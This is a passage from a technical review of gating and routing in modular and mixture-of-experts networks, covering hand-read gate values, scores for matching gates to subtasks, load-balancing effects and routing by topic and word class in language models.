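The double-addition figures are averages over all the architectures Dietz and Klakow tried, while the other figures cover only the five best models of each type. This selection matters little for the algorithmic task, because every SMFR with two to six layers was perfect.

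### Fifteen gate values read by hand

For the double-addition task, Dietz and Klakow looked at the gates of one small network on example inputs. It had 12 Multiplexer weights and 3 FNNR gates. The numbers fit a network with two layers and two blocks between them:

```
input:    first pair A1, A2   second pair A3, A4   indicator
             ↓  5 × 2 = 10 Multiplexer weights
             ↓  2 FNNR gates
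middle:   two blocks
             ↓  2 × 1 = 2 Multiplexer weights
             ↓  1 FNNR gate
output:   one block (the answer)
```

The Multiplexer gave each digit of the relevant pair a weight of 0.5 and each digit of the other pair a weight of 0, so when the indicator asked for the first pair, it computed $B_1 = 0.5A_1 + 0.5A_2$. Dietz and Klakow point out that a human would intuitively have moved the two digits into separate blocks instead.

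With one-hot digits, equal weights are an efficient way to prepare an addition. Take the digits 3 and 4, with the ten neurons in order from 0 to 9:

$$
\begin{aligned}
3 &\rightarrow (0,0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0)\\
4 &\rightarrow (0,0,0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0)\\
\text{average} &\rightarrow (0,0,0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0,0,0,0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The sum can still be recovered from the average. Multiplying each neuron's value by its digit and adding up gives $3\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac12=3.5$, which is half of 7. But 4 and 3 produce the same block as 3 and 4, so the order is lost. This helps with addition, because the rest of the network has to learn only 55 blocks instead of 100 ordered pairs. It would make subtraction impossible, because 4 − 3 and 3 − 4 would give the same block. The order is lost only when the weights are equal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the larger value would still mark the first digit.

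These gate values would also explain why the network generalises. A 3 and a 4 produce the same block whether they are in the first pair or the second. If the rest of the network receives only this block, it must give the same answer in both cases, even if the second pair never contained a 3 and a 4 during training. This follows from the gate values without statistics.

However, the deduction depends on which FNNR gates are open. At least one must be, because if all three were at 0, the network could only copy and average its input blocks. Given 3 and 4, it could return half a 3 and half a 4, but never a 7. The FNNR in the second layer reads only the two middle blocks. If it does the adding and both first-layer gates are closed, the irrelevant digits cannot affect the answer. But an FNNR in the first layer also reads the original blocks, including those with a Multiplexer weight of 0, so if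 its gate is open, the irrelevant pair can still affect the answer. Dietz and Klakow write that the gates of several FNNRs approached zero during training, but they don't say which ones stayed open.

The choice of network is another weakness. Dietz and Klakow picked this trial because it was simple and generalised well, but it apparently wasn't one of the 25 perfect ones, which all had at least five blocks between layers. They also don't describe the gates of a network that failed. If some failed networks had the same weights of 0.5 and 0, the routing could not explain why some networks succeeded and others failed. This comparison would have been easy to make, since they had more than 200 imperfect trials.

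Networks can also reach a perfect score without averaging. Seven of the 25 perfect trials used the discrete Gumbel-softmax gates, which cannot average two blocks. Someone who searched these networks for pairs of weights near 0.5 would find none, even though the networks had solved the task.

Dietz and Klakow base their claim of a correlation between gates and subtasks on observation by eye and give no correlation coefficient. The indicator is again among the inputs to the gates, so some dependence on it is expected. Reading the weights also shows how they depend on it. The weights of 0.5 are on the two digits that the task requires, which is more specific than a gate value that merely differs between two subtasks. The weights can be read this way because the contents of the input blocks are known. The middle blocks have no fixed contents, so a weight on one of them is about as hard to interpret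 as a weight on an expert.

Dietz and Klakow also didn't alter any gates in the trained network. Suppose the first pair is 3 and 4, the second pair is 8 and 8, and the indicator selects the first pair. If the network uses its Multiplexer weights as described, moving the two weights of 0.5 to the second pair should change the answer from 7 to 6.

The outcome can't be taken for granted. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested a different network, in which learned weights determine how much later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. On a controlled retrieval task, interventions showed that a route's average weight was a poor guide to how much the model's answer depended on that route.

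### Copying variables and reordering image strips

In the algorithmic task, each step should change one of the five variables and leave the other four the same. Dietz and Klakow report that the gates show the network copying the four blocks that should stay the same and altering only the one that should change. This reading is more secure than the one for double addition, because a Multiplexer weight of 1 on the same variable and an FNNR gate of 0 together produce an exact copy, so the copied blocks involve no hidden computation.

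The fifth variable's new value depends on whether C is greater than D. No indicator supplies this, so the network has to compute it. If the Multiplexer selected A when C is greater and B otherwise, its weights would track that condition. But the FNNR could also compute the whole result from the original blocks, in which case the Multiplexer weights need not follow the condition. Dietz and Klakow don't describe these weights.

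They also applied a fixed random rearrangement to all the neurons before each step, which scattered each variable's neurons over several blocks. One of 30 trials still generalised perfectly. The network in that trial must have learned to handle the scrambled input, but the weights on its input blocks would no longer correspond to single variables. These gates are therefore easy to read largely because of the format the researchers chose.

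The image networks were much larger, with about 4 million parameters, and Dietz and Klakow no longer read every gate. They followed three indicators over the course of training:

- **Sharpness** measures whether each new block draws on a single strip or on all four.
- **Difference between permutations** measures roughly how far the network undoes the rearrangement. It compares what the first layer passes on for different orders, after a correction for the known order.
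- **Fairness** measures whether the network uses all four strips equally or ignores some. MNIST digits sit mostly in the middle of the image, so a network can do fairly well without the outer strips.

None of the three is enough, as a few simple routing patterns show:

| What the first layer does | Sharp? | Same result for every order? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all four strips | no | yes | yes |
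| Leaves every strip where it is | yes | no | yes |
| Copies the same middle strip into all four blocks | yes | yes | no |
| Restores the original order | yes | yes | yes |

The Transformers apparently learned to average the strips. The average of four strips is the same in any order, so it removes the effect of the rearrangement without undoing it. It also discards which strip was where, and Dietz and Klakow think this is why the Transformers reached 97.5% early and then hardly improved. The better SMFRs restored the order in their first layer. More and more of them did so as training went on, which fits their late rise from 94.5% to 98.5%.

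This comparison covers good and bad runs, so it is broader evidence than the single double-addition network. It is still descriptive, because Dietz and Klakow give no values for the three indicators. Some other factor might also have made the runs that restore the order both perform better and route well.

Two variants of the network help with such doubts. In one, Dietz and Klakow biased the routing towards the ideal order for the first 300 training steps and then removed the bias. This variant reached 98.4% after 25,000 steps, compared with 94.5% for the normal SMFR, so good routing early in training does speed up learning. The result does not show what would happen if someone changed the route in a finished network.

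In the other variant, the FNNR no longer received the original blocks, only the Multiplexer's output. It scored 98.2% after 25,000 steps and 98.4% after 250,000, so on this task the extra input wasn't needed and slowed the network down. Removing it also makes the gates easier to trust. If the Multiplexer gives a strip a weight of 0 in every block, that strip's pixels cannot reach the FNNR directly. They can still affect the weights of the other strips, since the Multiplexer computes its weights from all the blocks, but this conveys much less information about them.

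### What the block-routing researchers did next

Dietz and Klakow said they would report a larger experiment in a later paper, but no direct sequel seems to have appeared. Two of their other projects deal with parts of the same problem.

*Comgra* (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that could replace some of the inspection by hand. The tool records a network's internal values during training and lets the user sort them by input types chosen before recording. A user could therefore record the gates separately for each subtask, at every stage of training, in both failed and successful runs. The tool can also compare the average sizes of the two branches of a residual connection, to check whether a calculation goes unused. In an FNNR, this would compare the average sizes of $(1-g_j)B_j$ and $g_jF_j$, which is more informative than $g_j$ alone. Dietz and colleagues don't report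 such an analysis of block-routing networks.

The other project puts a gate on a module whose function is known from the start. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) builds a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One trained component extracts the numbers and the operation from the text, the calculator computes the exact result, and a second component feeds the result back into the model, with a separate gate for each of the following tokens. The modified model solved 99% of the problems in a standard arithmetic test, compared with 70% for a model with the same number of parameters and the same training data but no calculator. For multiplication alone, the figures were 99% and 22%.

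This module is known to do arithmetic. The choice of operation is also explicit, because the training data specify which operation and numbers the calculator should receive for each example. The researchers trained the network to match that choice to the subtask, so the match isn't evidence about whether such matches arise on their own.

The gates on the calculator's output had no such labels. Dietz and Klakow write that these gates can learn values near zero for text without arithmetic. In support, they report that the calculator didn't hurt performance on non-arithmetic tasks, which used easily recognisable templates. But they give no gate values, and this result doesn't prove that the gates were closed, because the model might have performed just as well with them open.

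### Gates that come to mark a task without an indicator

In most of these networks, the task indicator reaches the gates as an input. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, removed it. Their network never receives the identity of the task or a signal that the task has changed. Its output is

$$y=\sum_p c_p\,W_p\,x,$$

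where each module is just a matrix $W_p$ and $c_p$ is its gate value. No router computes $c_p$ from the input. The gates are adjustable numbers that training updates along with the matrices, only much faster. Penalties keep them from becoming negative or too large, in place of a softmax or sigmoid.

In the basic experiment, two tasks alternate in long blocks of training, and each task is to reproduce the output of a fixed random matrix. At first, both modules relearn the current task in every block. Later, each module specializes in one task and hardly changes, while the gates switch between the modules. The network then adapts to a change of task much faster.

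Sandbrink and colleagues explain this by a feedback loop, which they derive in a simplified version of the model. Leaving out the penalties, the two updates are

$$\tau_w\frac{dw_p}{dt}=c_p\,(y^*-y) \qquad\qquad \tau_c\frac{dc_p}{dt}=w_p^{\top}(y^*-y).$$

Here $w_p$ is a two-number summary of how closely module $p$ matches each task, $y^*-y$ is the remaining error, and $\tau_w$ and $\tau_c$ set how slowly the modules and gates change. In the left-hand equation, a module with a closed gate learns nothing, which protects what it learned before. In the right-hand equation, a gate opens when its module's contribution would reduce the error, and it opens faster the more specialised the module is. Clear switching in turn makes the modules more specialised.

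This is stronger evidence that gates can track subtasks than a match with a supplied indicator. Sandbrink and colleagues also checked the modules themselves. Each module is a matrix, so they could compare it directly with the two matrices that generated the data, and they found that each module came to align with one of them. The network also has no bypass, so its output has to come from the gated modules.

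In a control without the penalties, and with gates that learned no faster than the modules, the network still reached a low error in each block. But it retrained both modules at every switch, and its gates did not separate the tasks. A network can therefore perform both subtasks well, one after the other, without any gate that marks which one is active.

Without an indicator of the current task, the gates change only in response to errors, so right after a switch they still have the values that suited the previous task. The tasks also have to come in blocks, because a single example leaves the gates little time to adjust. Most of the results concern linear networks and tasks chosen to be as different from each other as possible. As a limited proof of concept, Sandbrink and colleagues extended them to a non-linear image network that switches between two ways of classifying digits.

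## Scoring the match between gates and known subtasks

A network with 32 modules and 32 subtasks has 1,024 average gate values, too many to judge by eye. A score condenses them into one number, so researchers can compare networks and training methods. The most complete set of scores comes from *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, in which Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie trained about 20,000 models on tasks whose subtasks they had defined themselves.

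### Building the activation matrix

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the subtask labels before looking at any gate values.
2. Record the gate values on inputs that the network did not see in training.
3. Average each module's gate values within each subtask.
4. Compute the scores from these averages.
5. Do the same with shuffled labels, with random gates and for several training seeds (the random starting points of training runs).

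Held-out inputs matter because a router may have memorised training examples. It could then match their labels without learning anything general about the subtasks.

Each entry $A_{rm}$ of the activation matrix $A$ is the average gate value of module $m$ on subtask $r$. With softmax gates, each row sums to 1, so we can treat $A_{rm}$ as the probability that module $m$ runs on subtask $r$. With sigmoid gates, the gate values for each input must be divided by their sum before averaging.

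Here is a matrix for four equally common subtasks, modelled on an example by Mittal and colleagues:

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtask 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtask 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtask 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, $p(m)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Modules 1 and 2 serve one subtask each, module 4 serves two, and module 3 never runs. The bottom row weights every subtask equally, because weighting by frequency could make a perfect router appear to underuse modules whose subtasks are rare.

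### The five scores

Lower is better for all five scores. Two of them measure collapse, which here means that some modules get too little use. With $R$ subtasks and $R$ modules, they are

$$C_A=\frac{R}{R-1}\sum_{m}\max\!\left(0,\tfrac1R-p(m)\right)\qquad\qquad C_W=1-R\,\min_m p(m).$$

Average collapse, $C_A$, adds up how far the underused modules fall short of an even share. In the example only module 3 falls short, by 0.25, so $C_A=\tfrac43\cdot0.25\approx0.33$. Worst-case collapse, $C_W$, depends only on the least used module and is 1 here. If one module out of 32 were idle, $C_W$ would also be 1, but $C_A$ could be as low as 0.03.

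Neither collapse score depends on which subtask a module serves. Alignment does. It is the distance between $A$ and the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to subtasks:

$$s_d=\min_{P} d(A,P)$$

$P$ runs over all matrices with a single 1 in each row and column, and $d$ adds up the absolute differences between entries and divides the total by $2R$, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The nearest assignment to the example moves either subtask 3 or subtask 4 to module 3, which changes two entries by 1 each, so alignment is $2/8=0.25$. With 32 modules there are about $10^{35}$ possible assignments, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

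Inverse mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the subtask remains once one knows which module ran:

$$S_{IMI}=1-\frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r}p(m,r)\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

Identifying one of four equally likely subtasks takes two bits of information. In the example, if module 1 or 2 runs, we know the subtask and gain both bits. If module 4 runs, two subtasks remain possible and we gain one bit. Each case covers half of the inputs, so the average gain is 1.5 bits and $S_{IMI}=1-1.5/2=0.25$.

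Adaptation measures whether module use follows changes in the mix of subtasks. For each of many random mixes, one sorts the subtask frequencies and the module usage rates, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sorted lists. The score is the average of these sums. If the four subtasks make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the inputs, the modules in the example run on 40%, 30%, 0% and 30%. The sorted lists are (10, 20, 30, 40) and (0, 30, 30, 40), and the absolute differences add up to 20 percentage points, or 0.2.

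The scores for three other routers show why one number is not enough:

| Router | Average collapse | Worst-case collapse | Alignment | Inverse mutual information | Adaptation, for this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module per subtask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The example | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| All gates always 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One module for everything | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.2 |

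A router whose gates are always equal has no collapse, but its gates carry no information about the subtask. It gets the same alignment and inverse mutual information scores as a router that uses a single module for everything.

These definitions assume as many modules as subtasks, which is rare outside purpose-built experiments. Suppose two modules share all the additions and two others share all the multiplications. The subtask can always be identified from the module that runs, so the mutual information is one bit, the most that two subtasks allow. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of modules instead of the number of subtasks would give a score of 0.5 instead of 1, even though the modules separate the subtasks perfectly. Dividing by the smaller of the two logarithms is safer.

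Falke and colleagues avoid the problem with a measure they call routing purity. For each expert, they take the largest share of its tokens that comes from a single kind of text, then average these shares over the experts. If there are eight equally common kinds, an expert that receives tokens regardless of kind scores 1/8. They pair purity with a measure of how evenly the experts are used, which is average collapse reversed and without its scaling factor.

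### Soft gates get worse scores

Take two equally common subtasks and a router that always gives the right module 0.7 and the other 0.3. The right module ranks first on every input. Yet the inverse mutual information is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx0.88,$$

which is close to the 1 of a router that ignores the subtask. Even gates of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.29. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 of the four-module example, where one module is idle and another does double duty.

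The score reflects both whether the router ranks the modules correctly and how sharply it separates them. The score is still not wrong, because a module with a gate value of 0.3 does contribute to the output.

A router that gives the right module a gate of 0.7 on every input has the same activation matrix as one that gives it 1 on 70% of the inputs and 0 on the other 30%, where it picks the wrong module. One can tell them apart by setting the highest gate on each input to 1 and the others to 0, then computing the scores again. The first router's inverse mutual information then drops to 0, while the second's stays at 0.88.

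### What to compare a score with

Mutual information estimated from a finite sample is almost never zero, even if the gates have nothing to do with the labels. For $R$ subtasks, $M$ modules and $N$ independent inputs, chance adds roughly $(R-1)(M-1)/2N$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the score each time shows how large this effect is in a particular data set.

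The mutual information expected by chance can be large enough to matter. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons and noted which group responded most strongly to each image. In an ordinary network, the mutual information between this group and the 100 image classes was 0.036 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. If they used the 5,000 standard validation images for these classes, shuffling the labels would still give about 0.03 nats. The ordinary network's groups may therefore carry hardly any information about the class.

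Beating shuffled labels shows that the gates depend on the subtask, but not that training made them do so. An untrained router with random weights also responds differently to different inputs. Suppose it reads only the indicator and sends each of four subtasks to a fixed, randomly chosen module out of four. There are $4^4=256$ possible assignments. Their inverse mutual information averages about 0.34, and is 0.25 or lower in two thirds of them. So the four-module example, which looks like a partial division of labour, is what one would expect from an untrained router. The fair baseline is the same router before training, scored on the same inputs.

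A stricter version freezes the random router and trains the rest of the network around it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites such an experiment by Aquino-Michaels on sparse attention, where gates select which earlier tokens to use. Learned gates improved perplexity over frozen random ones by only 2.2% at 31 million parameters, and not at all at 1.7 billion. The proposed explanation is that the rest of the network, which has far more parameters than the gates, adapts to whatever routing it gets.

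Module numbering is arbitrary, so the adder may be module 1 with one training seed and module 2 with the next. Averaging the two activation matrices would then give 0.5 everywhere, even if both runs separated the subtasks perfectly. One should therefore compute the scores for each run and average those.

### The study with 20,000 models

Mittal and colleagues wanted to know whether modular networks really specialise and whether it helps them if they do. In their simplest task, the input consists of two random numbers and an indicator $c$ that selects one of $R$ rules, and the correct answer is

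$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2.$$

Each rule has its own pair of coefficients and counts as one subtask. Two other task families suit attention-based and recurrent modules, and in these the rule can change from one position in a sequence to the next.

The number of rules was 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, always equal to the number of modules. For each setting, the researchers drew five different sets of rules and trained five seeds on each. They compared four types of model, which differ in what determines the gates:

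| Model | What determines the gate values | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | no gates, one large network | 10.8% |
| Modular | the numbers and the indicator | 7.3% |
| Modular-op | the indicator only | 20.5% |
| GT-Modular | set by hand: 1 for the rule's own module, 0 for the others | 61.4% |

Perfect routing clearly helped, and ordinary learned routing won least often. Compared with monolithic networks alone, ordinary modular networks won 59.6% of the time, often by a small margin. With few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well or better.

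The scores agree with this ranking. Learned gates specialised better than random ones and far worse than perfect routing, and their specialisation deteriorated as the number of rules grew. Collapse also increased with the number of rules. On this measure the learned gates did worse than random gates, which use all the modules equally. (One caption in the paper describes learning as reducing collapse, but that contradicts both the text and the definition of the scores.)

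Ordinary training often doesn't find even a trivial routing solution. In the model whose gates depend only on the indicator, the router could reach a perfect score by learning to copy the indicator or any permutation of it. The model still fell well short, and specialised only marginally better than the ordinary modular network.

Some of the gap may arise because all the learned gates in the study are soft, while the hand-set gates are exactly 0 or 1. A learned router that always ranked the right module first would therefore still get a worse score. Scores for rounded gates would settle this, but the study does not include them. Comparing alignment across different numbers of rules also requires the random baseline, because uninformative gates score $1-1/R$, which rises from 0.5 with two rules to 0.97 with 32. Mittal and colleagues also acknowledged in the first version of the paper that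 they used generic training settings rather than tuning them for each model.

### What later studies have revisited

The networks in that study learned from the task alone, without load balancing. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) used load balancing and reports balanced use of the experts in two image classifiers, one with soft gates and one with top-2 routing. Its class-by-expert matrices show that most experts are strongly tied to one or two classes, and that one or two experts contribute to many.

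Balancing can also hinder specialisation, as Falke and colleagues found with their model trained on eight languages. Balancing within a single text, which is in one language, pushes tokens of that language towards all the experts. Balancing over many texts allows experts to specialise in one language each. Whether they balanced within or across texts mattered more than which of four balancing methods they used. They repeated the comparison with models of 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All three models used their experts about equally evenly, so a collapse score would not have distinguished them, but balancing over more sequences gave a lower prediction error.

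The evidence on whether specialisation gets harder with more modules is less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with a conventional softmax router and measured the mutual information between its selected module and the image class, as a fraction of the maximum. The fraction was 0.36 with 4 modules, 0.38 with 8 and 0.33 with 16, so it did not decline steadily. Accuracy did fall, from 57.6% to 55.5% and then 51.0%. The experiment is not a direct replication, since it kept the number of classes at 100 throughout.

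Theoretical work now supports the view that learned routers fall short because of their training rather than a lack of capacity. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that a Transformer with one mixture-of-experts layer can send each fact-recall task in a set to its own expert. In their experiments on synthetic facts, adding a training objective that used the task labels produced a much clearer match between tasks and experts than standard objectives did.

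The finding that perfect routing works best has changed the most. It holds when the supplied subtasks are the right way to divide the work, which Mittal and colleagues ensured by generating the data from them. With real data, the chosen subtasks may not be the right division. Falke and colleagues built a reference router that reserves four of 32 experts for each of eight languages. When they forced every token to follow it, the model did worse than with any learned router. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages, so assigning them by language is arbitrary. The reference router beat every learned one when Falke and colleagues applied it only to the half of the tokens that most clearly belonged to one language.

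Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, found a case where learned routing worked better than routing by category label. Their network compresses sketches from five categories, such as cats and pencils, and an expert redraws each one. Routing by category gave an error of 16.6. Learned routing gave about 15.7 with seven experts and also did better with most other numbers of experts. Some cat sketches show only a face and resemble the sketches of human faces, so category isn't the most useful way to divide the sketches for redrawing.

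With *SpecDrop* (2026), routing by supplied category raised accuracy by 16.15 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and by 6.53 points on the larger ImageNet. On ordinary text, where the categories are fuzzy, it made no difference beyond the variation between seeds. Part of the gain on images may come from the category label itself, which only this model receives and which could narrow down the possible answers. The 2022 comparison avoids this problem because all four types of model received the indicator.

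A learned router with a mediocre score may divide the task better than the labels do. To check, one can train a second model with routing forced to follow the labels. If the second model performs worse than the first, the labels are a poor standard for judging the first model's gates.

### Functional divisions that the gates do not show

A poor score also doesn't prove that a network lacks modules. In the four-module example, module 4 serves two subtasks but may use a separate set of weights for each, which its gate values would not show. Studies of networks without marked-off modules suggest that this is realistic.

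Csordás and colleagues looked for such divisions with weight masks, which delete the weights that a subtask does not need. Each weight has its own logit, which sets the probability of keeping it. During mask training, they sampled each weight as kept or deleted, so the mask couldn't change the network's function by rescaling weights.

They chose weights instead of neurons because two subtasks can use the same neuron through different connections. They compare neurons to wires that carry information while the weights do the computing. The same applies to gates. A gate in a recurrent network can respond to the current input through one set of weights and to the network's memory through another, so you can't tell from its value alone which set opened it.

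In the networks trained to add and multiply, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. In a second experiment, networks added two separate pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks did not reuse one adder for both pairs. After the researchers deleted the weights that a feed-forward network needed for the first pair, it still added the second pair correctly 94% of the time, but the first pair only 20% of the time. In a recurrent network, the figures were 100% and 2%.

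These networks had learned addition twice, dividing the work quite cleanly between two groups of weights according to where the numbers came from. Someone who scored them against a single "addition" label would find one subtask spread over both groups and might conclude that the networks were poorly organised. The same can happen with gates, which is a good reason to score them against more than one set of labels, all fixed in advance.

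Divisions between subtasks can also be invisible in single neurons and weights. Suppose one subtask uses the sum of two neurons' activations and another uses the difference. Switching off either neuron damages both subtasks, so neither neuron looks specialised. But removing the sum and leaving the difference intact disables only the first subtask. The two subtasks occupy separate subspaces, or sets of directions in the space of activations.

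Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such subspaces in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They compared one task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with another that requires picking the stronger of two stimuli. Their test is double dissociation: removing one part should impair only the first task, and removing another part only the second. In networks with the tanh activation function, the score for this was:

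| What the researchers removed | Double dissociation |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons chosen by how active they are in each task | 0.00 |
| The best groups of neurons that a search could find | 0.08 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the activations | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more general linear map | 0.47 |

Networks with a different activation function, softplus, already scored 0.59 at the level of neurons. So a design choice unrelated to the tasks can affect how visible a division is.

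The search for subspaces uses the task labels, so a flexible enough search could create a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues guard against this by limiting how far the map can distort the activations and by testing on held-out data. For the recurrent networks, they also measured how each removal affected task performance. Their evidence for vision and language models is weaker because they checked only whether images or sentences with a shared property, such as style or grammar, lie close together in the right subspace.

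Even among fixed groups of neurons, the amount of information a module carries about the subtask may not match how much the network depends on that module. Rossigneux and Haroun switched off each of the four groups in their image classifiers and compared the drop in accuracy on the classes for which that group was usually the most active with the drop on all other classes. The first drop was 10.6 points larger than the second in an ordinary network and 11.0 points larger in a network trained to have specialised groups, although the most active group in the specialised network carried more than ten times as much information about the class.

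## Topics, word classes and word senses as labels for routing in language models

Researchers have scored language models' gates on ordinary text using four kinds of label: the text's subject, its language, and each word's grammatical class and meaning. These labels overlap. For example, texts about mathematics and law use different words, so a router that responds only to single words will also seem to respond to the subject.

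Suppose that one group of words makes up 80% of the tokens in mathematical texts and 20% in legal texts, and that the router sends these words to expert 1 and all other words to expert 2. Expert 1 then receives 80% of the mathematical tokens and 20% of the legal ones, which looks like specialisation in mathematics even though the router sends each word to the same expert in both kinds of text.

### Topics

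Mixtral 8x7B is a language model with 32 layers, each containing 8 experts, 2 of which run on each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports which experts the model selected in its first layer, a middle layer and its last layer on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source. In all three layers, the distribution of selected experts was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

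Single tokens showed clearer patterns. Indentation in Python code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, and words such as "self" often did too. In the middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert in 24% to 28% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for random assignment. Neighbouring tokens are therefore not independent observations, so a test that shuffles topic labels should shuffle them between whole documents, not between tokens.

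Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, found much more division by topic in their model, which selects 8 of 64 experts per layer, than in Mixtral. They measured the share of a domain's tokens on which each expert runs. With random routing, this share would be 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. On specialised text, many OLMoE experts were far above or below 12.5%, and one expert in the first layer ran on nearly all arXiv tokens. On general web text, the model used its experts much more evenly. Mixtral's experts stayed close to 25% in every layer on the same domains, so the choice of texts does not explain the difference.

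Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts specialize less than OLMoE's because Mixtral was upcycled. Upcycling copies the feed-forward network of an ordinary trained model into every expert, so the experts begin with the same weights and may stay similar. This is still a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in training data and number of experts. A Mixtral expert can be chosen at most four times as often as chance, while an OLMoE expert can reach eight times. A proper test would train two models that differ only in how their experts are initialized.

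There is better evidence for another explanation, the batch of text over which training balances the load, which also made the difference in the eight-language model of Falke and colleagues. A common balancing penalty is

$$L = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $p_i$ is that expert's average gate value before selection. Training software usually computes the penalty separately for each micro-batch, the few texts that one processor handles at a time. These texts often come from a single domain.

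Suppose a router chooses one of two experts for each token. Given two texts of equal length, one of code and one of prose, it sends all the code to expert 1 and all the prose to expert 2, with gate values close to 1. If $f$ and $p$ are computed for each text alone, both are about $(1, 0)$ for the code and $(0, 1)$ for the prose, and the penalty is 2, the highest possible. If they are computed over both texts together, both are $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the same routing has a penalty of 1, the value for perfect balance.

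Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, trained models with balancing over each micro-batch and with balancing over the whole batch. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, many experts ran on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Whole-batch balancing also lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04 in a model with 3.4 billion parameters. In a control, they computed the balancing penalty on as few tokens as a micro-batch contains, but drew them at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of the texts, not from the number of tokens.

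The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar comparison between two models with 16 billion parameters. One used a penalty to balance the load within each text, and the other used selection biases adjusted over whole batches. The second showed more specialisation on three domains of the Pile. The report gives no such comparison for DeepSeek-V3 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak penalty within each text, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

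These results suggest that topic patterns should be easier to find in newer models. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the early model OpenMoE balanced over micro-batches, while Qwen3 balances over the whole batch. However, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), which describes experts by learned features instead of broad topics, repeated the comparison across parts of the Pile on a newer model and again found little difference between the parts.

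Even where topic predicts routing, the underlying cause may be vocabulary. In one middle layer of OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found an expert that often ran on words for family members and was among the most used on books. Another ran on units and other measurement terms, which are common in both scientific papers and code. They concluded that specialisation by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked.

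Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested whether vocabulary alone explains the differences between domains. They looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models and measured the size of each neuron's contribution, including its expert's gate value. For each domain, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in every layer with the largest contributions. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Most of this gap remained when they compared only token types that occur in all the domains, so the domain affects how these models process the same token.

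Plots of whole experts can look uniform partly because the neurons that matter for one domain mostly sit in experts that serve other domains too. Zhou and colleagues identified the experts with a surplus of a domain's neurons, then measured routing on new text. As a group, these experts had a share of the routing 4 to 26 percentage points higher on their own domain than on the others. However, the domains included code and Chinese text, which differ far more from each other than biology and philosophy papers do.

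### Word classes

Mixtral's routing of indentation and keywords suggested that routers respond to syntax. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) tested this with 5,000 English sentences in which every word had a part-of-speech label, such as noun, verb or punctuation.

One measure was the combined share of the experts that processed the most tokens of a word class in a given layer, counting as many experts as the model selects per token. In Phi-3.5-MoE, which selects 2 of 16 experts, this share averaged 48%, compared with 12.5% under uniform routing. For punctuation it reached 85% in one layer. The uniform baseline is too lenient, because picking the busiest experts gives a high share whenever some experts process many tokens of every class. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the mix of word classes that each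 expert receives with the mix in the whole collection. It also showed differences in all six models.

Antoine and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict a token's class from its expert path, the sequence of experts that it passes through across the layers:

| Model | Experts selected per layer | Accuracy from the expert path |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 89% |
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 86% |
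| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 84% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 82% |
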